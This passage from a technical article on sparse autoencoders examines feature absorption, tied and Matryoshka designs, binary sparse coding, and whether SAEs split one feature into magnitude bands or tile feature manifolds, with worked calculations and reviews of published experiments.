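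Recall doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't measure activation strength. The general latent detects 80% of feature 0's firings when strengths are constant and over 99% when the standard deviation is 0.1. Even then, the combined latent represents most of feature 0 when both features fire.

The main absorption measure in *A is for Absorption* can also miss partial absorption. It counts a case only if none of the general latents fire and one other latent has a dominant effect on the model's output, so Chanin and colleagues say it probably underestimates absorption. They also describe a variant that divides each latent's contribution along the feature's direction by the total amount present in the input. In run 2, the general latent's share would be 22% at a strength of 1.00, 13% at 0.90 and zero at 0.75. The variant can count a case even if the general latent has a small share, so the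 number of cases it finds depends on the limit set for that share. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for language-model SAEs, includes methods for detecting partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

The specific feature's strength matters too. In run 2, when both features fire, the general latent's activation is roughly s₀ − 0.78s₁, where s₀ and s₁ are the strengths of features 0 and 1. If feature 0 stayed at 1 and feature 1 rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the activation would fall from 0.61 to 0.06. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues call this pattern soft absorption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), and test for it by correlating the activations of general latents with those of their more specific latents. They found that both hard and soft absorption damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data.

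### Penalties that count latents

An L0 penalty removes shrinkage but still favors absorption. With λ = 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.1, using two separate latents on a joint firing adds 1.28 to the loss. A combined latent that adjusts its activation to fit each input adds 0.64 plus an average squared error of 0.005. Activating the general latent as well would lower the loss only if it removed more than 0.64 of squared error, so it would almost never fire on joint firings. A spread that causes partial absorption under L1 could therefore cause nearly complete absorption under L0.

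Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, using 12 features with constant strengths and a budget of two active latents per input. The budget may have contributed, because an average of 2.14 features are active per input, given their firing rates. Full absorption would reduce the average number of latents needed to 1.9, so the SAE had to either absorb some features or drop some to stay within its budget.

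Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different trade-off under an L0 penalty, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. Each of k active children adds one unit of a shared direction and α units of its own. Using a latent for each child costs λk, while using only the shared latent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

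This formula agreed with a direct comparison of the losses in all 30 synthetic settings, as expected, since both used the same losses. Trained TopK SAEs gave stronger evidence, switching within one latent of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. All children had the same constant strength. If their strengths varied around a mean of 1, the average error and the penalty needed to give the shared latent the lower loss would both be 1 + CV² times as large. Both would double for an exponential distribution.

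### Tied encoders and nested dictionaries

In a tied SAE, each latent's encoder row is the same as its decoder column. The follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that tying solves absorption in the four-feature model, where all strengths are constant. If a tied SAE had the columns d₀ and (d₀ + d₁)/√2, the combined latent would activate at 0.71 even when feature 0 fired alone. The reconstruction would then contain 1.5 units of feature 0 and 0.5 of feature 1, instead of 1 and 0.

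This argument also holds when strengths vary. With perpendicular features and enough latents, a tied SAE that has learned the true directions recovers every strength correctly, apart from any shrinkage. Tying should therefore also prevent partial absorption in this model, although the published test does not cover that case.

Tying no longer works when there are fewer latents than features, as is probably true for language models. *Broken Latents* tests a tied SAE with five latents on 20 perpendicular features. Each feature always fires at the same strength, and these strengths range from 20 down to 1. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the squared error. When features 5 and 7 could fire only with feature 12, the latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12.

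A Matryoshka SAE reduces the incentive for absorption in another way, because its early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested one on a tree of features that were either on or off, so this test also had no magnitude spread. Parent latents kept firing when their children fired, while those in a standard SAE stopped firing.

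*Broken Latents* warns that an early latent may learn a mixture of a parent and its children. In a model with one parent, two children and one unrelated feature, an SAE with a single latent learned a mixture of the three related features. Calculated without bias terms, this latent's activation is about 0.83 for the parent alone and 1.22 for the parent with one child, although the parent's strength is 1 in both cases. The activation would therefore overstate the parent's strength when a child is present, whereas partial absorption makes the parent look weaker.

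### Peaks in the activation histogram

Activation histograms can reveal mixed latents. In the five-latent experiment, the histograms of latents that tracked one feature had a single peak, while those of the two mixed latents had four. A mixed latent fired strongly when its main feature was present and weakly when feature 12 was present without it. Each level split into two because the latent also contained a small negative component of the other specific feature.

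*Broken Latents* uses these peaks to repair the SAE. During training, it sets a threshold for each latent at 0.7 times its recent maximum activation. Whenever an activation is below the threshold, an extra loss pushes the latent's direction to be perpendicular to that input. This produced clean latents in the toy model, but the team struggled to make it work on language models. They suspect that the peaks in real SAEs overlap or that each latent absorbs too many features.

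One of the researchers notes in a comment below the post that the toy models assume features fire at a roughly fixed magnitude. If a model uses weak activations to represent uncertainty, the histogram may have a very wide peak or no clear peak.

At wider spreads, the histogram could look clean even though the combined latent still carried part of feature 0. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the general latent has peaks at about 1.00 and 0.22, which are easy to tell apart. At 0.3, the peaks would be at about 1.00 and 0.71, only about one standard deviation apart. Two normal distributions of equal size and width merge into one hump when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so the histogram would show only one peak.

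The threshold could also penalise real firings. If a feature's strengths are exponentially distributed, the strongest of 1,000 firings is typically about 7.5 times the mean, so the threshold would be about 5.2 times the mean. About 99.5% of the feature's firings would be below it, and the extra loss would push the latent away from the feature it should represent. Two peaks can also come from one feature with two typical strengths.

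### Do wider SAEs recover both features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the true dictionary is the only efficient one if the strengths of every possible combination of features vary enough. Two features that always fire together at strength 1 fail this condition, because their joint strengths are always (1, 1). Varying the ratio of their strengths solves this for the pair, but a child that never fires without its parent still violates the condition, since some combinations never occur.

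A separate theorem on feature hierarchies predicts that large enough SAEs with suitable sparsity recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of up to 131,072 latents. For word prefixes, geography and species, recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, parent features became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned at larger sizes.

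These results are encouraging but do not rule out partial absorption. In the theory, a latent recovers a feature's activations if some threshold on the latent predicts well whether the feature fired. The general latent in run 2 would pass this test with a threshold just above zero, even though its activation is only 0.22 on a joint firing where feature 0 has strength 1.

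## One feature divided into magnitude bands

An SAE could represent a feature of varying strength with several latents, each covering a different range of strengths (a magnitude band). One latent would fire when the feature is weak and another when it is strong, although both would have the same decoder direction. Anyone who treats each latent as a separate feature would then count this feature several times, and miss many of its firings when looking at only one of the latents.

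### Latents that are only on or off

Bands are clearly useful if latents are binary, so that each adds either its whole decoder column or nothing. Suppose a feature's strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. If one latent fires whenever the feature does, its best column has length 0.5, the mean strength. The mean squared error is then the variance of the strengths, 1/12. Since the mean squared strength is 1/3, the reconstruction loses 25% of the feature's energy.

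With m equal bands, each latent's column can have a length equal to its band's midpoint. The error then falls to 1/(12m²), so four bands lose only about 1.6% of the energy.

An SAE can do slightly better by keeping every latent off for the weakest firings, which reconstructs them as zero. The best bands are then each 2/(2m + 1) wide, the silent range below them is half that width, and the lost share is 1/(2m + 1)².

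| Latents for the feature | Energy lost if one latent always fires | Energy lost if the weakest firings stay at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Each extra band uses a latent that could have represented another feature. According to the last column, a second band removes a further 7.1% of the feature's energy, while a first latent for a new feature removes 89% of that feature's energy. If the two features have the same distribution of strengths and there is no interference, the second band reduces total error more when its feature fires at least 12.5 times as often as the new one. For a third band, the ratio must be about 45. Firing rates in SynthSAEBench differ by a factor of 800, so a binary SAE trained on such data could reduce its total error by splitting its most frequent features.

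The encoder also has to activate the right latent, which it can do if only the highest-scoring latent for each feature activates. When the feature has strength s, a latent whose column has length v gets the score sv − v²/2, which is highest for the latent whose column length is closest to s. With four bands, the columns have lengths 0.22, 0.44, 0.67 and 0.89. At a strength of 0.7, their scores are 0.13, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.23, so the third latent activates.

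Without competition, all four latents would fire because all four scores are positive. Latents with simple thresholds can still reach the same accuracy by adding their outputs. Four columns of length 0.22 switch on one after another as the strength rises, and their sum takes the same four levels in turn. This nested code uses an average of 2.2 active latents per firing, compared with 0.9 for exclusive bands.

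### Binary sparse coding on language models

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders with binary latents. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but predicts the output of a model component from that component's input. Their models keep the k highest scores on each token, as TopK does, and then replace every positive score with 1.

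Weak activations make many latents hard to interpret, which motivated the effort to remove them. For example, one latent in an ordinary transcoder for SmolLM2-135M seems to fire inside Python docstrings in the top seven deciles of its activation range. In the lower deciles, it fires in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code.

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then use that explanation to classify 50 texts on which the latent fired and 50 random texts on which it did not. In the detection task, this model decides whether a text activates the latent at all. In the fuzzing task, it decides whether a highlighted token does. On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on the fuzzing task in every layer tested and at every k, but they reconstructed less accurately and raised SmolLM2-135M's prediction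 loss more.

The gain in interpretability disappeared when each latent was weighted by how often it fired. Some latents in the binary transcoder for layer 9 fired very often, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No latent in the continuous version fired on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that binary training moves the information in weak activations into these frequent latents, and do not recommend binary coders for most purposes.

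Their results for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B are more favourable. The table gives F1 scores averaged over four layers.

| Task | Weighted by firing rate? | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | No | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection | No | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary transcoder still leads after weighting. But these scores come from one training run per method, while the smaller model's results are averaged over three, so they justify repeating the experiment at scale more than rejecting the negative conclusion.

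The paper does not report checking for magnitude bands, for example by testing whether several binary latents share a decoder direction or cover different strengths of one feature. The very frequent latents are not evidence of bands, because latents for exclusive bands fire less often than the feature they divide, and even the most frequent latent in a nested code fires no more often than its feature.

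The transcoders are a better place to look for exclusive bands than the SAEs, because Quirke and colleagues let the transcoders' decoder columns take any length, while SAE columns usually have length 1. A binary latent with a column of length 1 adds a vector of length 1 whenever it is active, so an SAE could represent a strength of 3 only by activating several latents together. The same paper tests the GroupMax activation function, which divides the latents into k groups and keeps the largest score in each. If several latents for one feature ended up in the same group, only the one with the largest score could be active, as in the four-band example.

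### Why continuous latents do not need bands

Magnitude bands are much less useful for continuous latents, because a continuous latent can vary its activation. Feature C, from the earlier examples, fires at 1 or 3, and a single latent with a unit-length column can output both values. Two latents with this same column could also represent C, with one outputting 1 for the weak firings and the other outputting 3 for the strong ones. The reconstruction would still be exact, each firing would have the same L1 penalty, and one latent would be active each time. The loss is therefore the same for both arrangements, but the second uses up a latent that could have represented another feature.

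Most encoders cannot produce the second arrangement. If the rest of the input stays fixed, a latent's raw score changes by a constant amount for each unit of the feature's strength. A score that is positive at strength 1 and negative at strength 3 must be falling, so it is also positive at 0. A latent meant to fire only when the feature is weak would also fire when the feature is absent.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe the same limit geometrically in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. They trained SAEs on two-dimensional clusters of points, some close to the origin and others farther out. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a far cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score of 0.5 on a near one, because a half-space that contains the near cluster also contains parts of others.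 The clusters represented separate concepts, not different strengths of one feature, but a latent for weak firings would have the same problem. The limit also applies to gated SAEs, which are equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs, and to BatchTopK SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training.

TopK latents are less restricted because a latent with a positive score can stay off when others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A latent for strong firings could therefore turn off a latent for weak ones.

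However, competition does not give exact bands for continuous latents. To reconstruct every strength in its band exactly, a latent's activation must be proportional to the feature's strength. If two latents have this property, the one whose score rises faster with strength has the higher score at every strength, and if the scores rise equally fast, they are always equal. Biases could give each latent the higher score in a different range, but they would also distort the activations. Binary latents avoid this conflict because their scores only determine which latent fires.

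Hindupur and colleagues also propose an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned points instead of its projection on learned directions. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both the near and far clusters. SpaDE could divide a feature by strength, because two of its points could lie at different distances along one direction. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can produce overly specialised latents, and in this experiment it appeared to split one cluster into two.

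### Could a second latent correct a bias?

A short calculation suggests that continuous latents would not benefit from using a second band to correct for the encoder's bias, though as of October 2026 nobody appears to have tested this in a trained SAE. A ReLU latent's negative bias keeps out interference but subtracts a constant from every firing. The second band would be a latent with the same direction that could, in principle, add the constant back for strong firings.

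Suppose a feature fires at strength 2 or 4 equally often, and a bias of −1 reduces these strengths to 1 and 3. The best multiplier, 1.4, gives 1.4 and 4.2. Rescaling therefore leaves the weak firings too low and the strong ones slightly too high, as it does after shrinkage under an L1 penalty. A second latent that fired only on the strong ones would raise them further, so its best output is zero.

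The result holds for any distribution of strengths above the threshold. After the best rescaling, a single ReLU latent gives values that are too low just above its threshold and too high at the top of the range. A second ReLU latent with a higher threshold and the same decoder direction can only increase the values at the top of the range.

A second latent with the opposite decoder direction could help by subtracting from the first. If the first latent's output were doubled to 2 and 6, the second could subtract 2 from the strong firings, and both strengths would be exact. But the average L1 penalty would rise from 2.8 to 5, and both latents would be active on every strong firing. The second latent would be correcting the first rather than dividing the feature into magnitude bands with it.

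Such a pair would have similar encoder directions and opposite decoder directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which studies latents that fire unusually often, describes a different kind of pair. Its measure of opposition between two latents approaches its maximum only when both their encoder directions and their decoder directions are nearly opposite. These pairs can divide one axis by sign, with one latent covering the positive side and the other covering the negative side.

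Adding a binary latent could correct the bias exactly. In the same example, the ReLU latent would output 1 and 3, and a binary latent with a column of length 1 would add 1 to each. The two latents would fire on the same inputs, so they would not divide the feature into magnitude bands either. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous latents in future designs, though for a different reason. A JumpReLU latent does not need this correction because its threshold leaves the activations above it unchanged.

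### A direction that turns as the strength grows

The case for using several latents is stronger if the feature's direction changes with its magnitude. Suppose weak firings have length 1 and strong ones length 3, both are equally common, and their directions differ by some angle. A single latent has to compromise between the two directions, and the strong firings dominate because the error is squared. The table shows the calculated result for the best single decoder column.

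| Angle | Cosine similarity | Total energy lost | Weak firings' energy lost | Encoder row length needed for separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.8 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.3% | 21% | 2.0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 7.3% | 70% | 1.2 |

Two latents would remove all of this error. They can also exclude each other without competition, because an encoder row can be perpendicular to the strong direction and still respond to the weak one. The last column gives the length this row needs to respond to the weak firing with a value of 1. A row along the weak direction needs only length 1, so at 10° the separate latents would receive nearly six times as much interference. At small angles, the extra latent would give an SAE almost no benefit and would make the reading much noisier.

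If a feature's direction changes a lot with magnitude, separate latents for each band become worthwhile, but their decoder directions will clearly differ. If a feature is a single direction, these latents represent parts of a curve rather than bands of one feature.

Language models represent some quantities this way. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has written, and it represents this count as a position on a curve in activation space. Families of latents divide the curve between them, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. Different counts correspond to different directions in this model, rather than to different strengths of a single feature.

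### Tiling a circle and varying its radius

A feature manifold is a curved set of points in activation space that represents one concept with many values, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. When several latents each cover part of a manifold, researchers say the SAE tiles it. Magnitude bands would tile a straight line in the same way, with each latent covering one range of magnitudes.

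In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether tiling could waste most of a large SAE's latents. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1 and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. For some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. In a simulation where extra latents kept reducing the loss on one common feature and every other feature needed only one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

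They then varied the radius, which corresponds to magnitude, between 0.5 and 2. Tiling stopped, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues think the SAEs had probably learned an ordinary set of axes, with one latent for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative side.

A latent's threshold may explain why one feature is divided into magnitude bands. If a latent fires when the projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on either side of that direction at radius 1. At radius 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. Latents that cover the circle without overlapping at one radius therefore overlap at larger radii and leave gaps at smaller ones.

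This experiment is the closest published test for magnitude bands, and its result is negative. If separate latents for short and long vectors had reduced the loss, the loss should have kept falling beyond two latents per dimension. However, the test was mild because the vectors varied little in length. In two dimensions, a radius between 0.5 and 2 has a coefficient of variation of only about 0.3, whether the points are spread evenly over the area or over the radius. Latents in both designs also fire on half-spaces, so they could not have formed exclusive bands of radius. A TopK SAE, a binary SAE or SpaDE would have been a more demanding test.

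### Manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small group of latents spans the manifold and fires together on all of it. In shattering, different latents cover different regions with little overlap. In dilution, many latents overlap without forming a compact group. Latents that each fire only within their own magnitude band would be a case of shattering.

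Their synthetic data contain 48 manifolds of eight types in 128 dimensions, with four active on each input. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and budgets of 3 to 25 active latents per input. Capture was best at a budget of around 4. Smaller budgets shattered the manifolds, and larger ones diluted them.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of magnitude. Circles and spheres come in six radii from 0.5 to 3, but Bhalla and colleagues rescale every manifold to the same root-mean-square length before training, so all the circles end up with radius 1. Distance from the centre still varies within some shapes, including flat disks and line segments. A centred segment is almost a single feature with uniformly distributed strengths, but it runs through zero, so it needs one latent for each side. Comparing segments with different strength distributions would test for bands directly, but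 the paper does not include this comparison.

They also trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that fired for a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, different latents covered different days. Across the manifolds they tested, the SAEs needed many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution.

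Temperature is the most interesting case for magnitude, because Bhalla and colleagues describe its representation as a line. If its latents were bands of one direction, their decoder columns should be almost identical. Bhalla and colleagues compared the top three latents for each of temperature, colours and days, and found that decoder similarity did not show which latents belonged together. Whether latents tended to fire together or separately was much more informative. This is weak evidence against bands, since it covers only three temperature latents.

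### Looking for bands in a trained SAE

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown magnitude bands in an SAE trained on a language model. A convincing example would need two latents that have nearly identical decoder directions and activate in the same contexts, but over separate ranges of strength.

Few latents seem to meet the first requirement, which is easy to check. Michaud and colleagues measured how close each decoder column was to its nearest neighbour in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined further, which had about 262,000 latents, all such neighbours were dead. They never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so they could not cover a band.

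An SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-duplicates. Michaud and colleagues note that these could be copies, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage because two copies that each supply half of the activation incur the same penalty as one latent. Such copies fire together, whereas latents for different magnitude bands would almost never do so. The paper does not report how strongly the Inception latents fire, so they remain good candidates for a search for magnitude bands.

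Bands would also be awkward for methods that decide whether two latents represent the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that comparing decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model and written explanations can lead to different conclusions. Two bands would have matching decoder directions but almost opposite activation patterns. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recommends decoder similarity as the measure of redundancy because latents with different encoders can still have similar decoders. That measure would correctly flag bands as related but would not distinguish them from copies.

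Comparing SAEs of different sizes would produce more candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls a latent in a larger SAE a reconstruction latent if its decoder direction closely matches that of a latent in a smaller SAE. If several reconstruction latents matched the same small-SAE latent and rarely fired together, they might be magnitude bands of one feature.

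Activations can be a misleading check of the second requirement. Biases and column lengths differ between latents, so an activation of 2 may not mean the same strength in both. A better measure subtracts the contributions of all other latents from the input and projects the remainder onto the shared direction. If the requirement is met, the two latents' histograms of this projection should have little overlap.

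The last requirement rules out latents that differ in topic and only happen to differ in strength. For example, the separate latent for the Arabic prefix "al-" in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues was a split by context. Partial absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in their toy models, can also give a latent a separate range of weak activations, but those activations depend on whether a second feature is present.

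Researchers could hold the context fixed by editing the activation vector directly. They would take an input on which the weak-range latent fires and add more of the shared direction, changing nothing else. If the latents divide the feature into magnitude bands, the weak-range latent should switch off and the strong-range latent switch on at a particular strength. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the weak-range latent cannot switch off as strength increases unless it also fires when the feature is absent. Any separate ranges found in these SAEs must therefore come from differences in context or from a feature direction that changes with strength.

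Running the test on synthetic data would show whether the whole procedure works. The features could have known and nearly perpendicular directions, exponentially distributed strengths, and firing rates that vary by a factor of 1,000. A binary SAE with GroupMax and free column lengths should produce bands for the most frequent features if their latents end up in the same groups, while a JumpReLU SAE should have one latent per feature. If the binary SAE produced no bands, that would suggest training does not find them even where they would clearly reduce the error.
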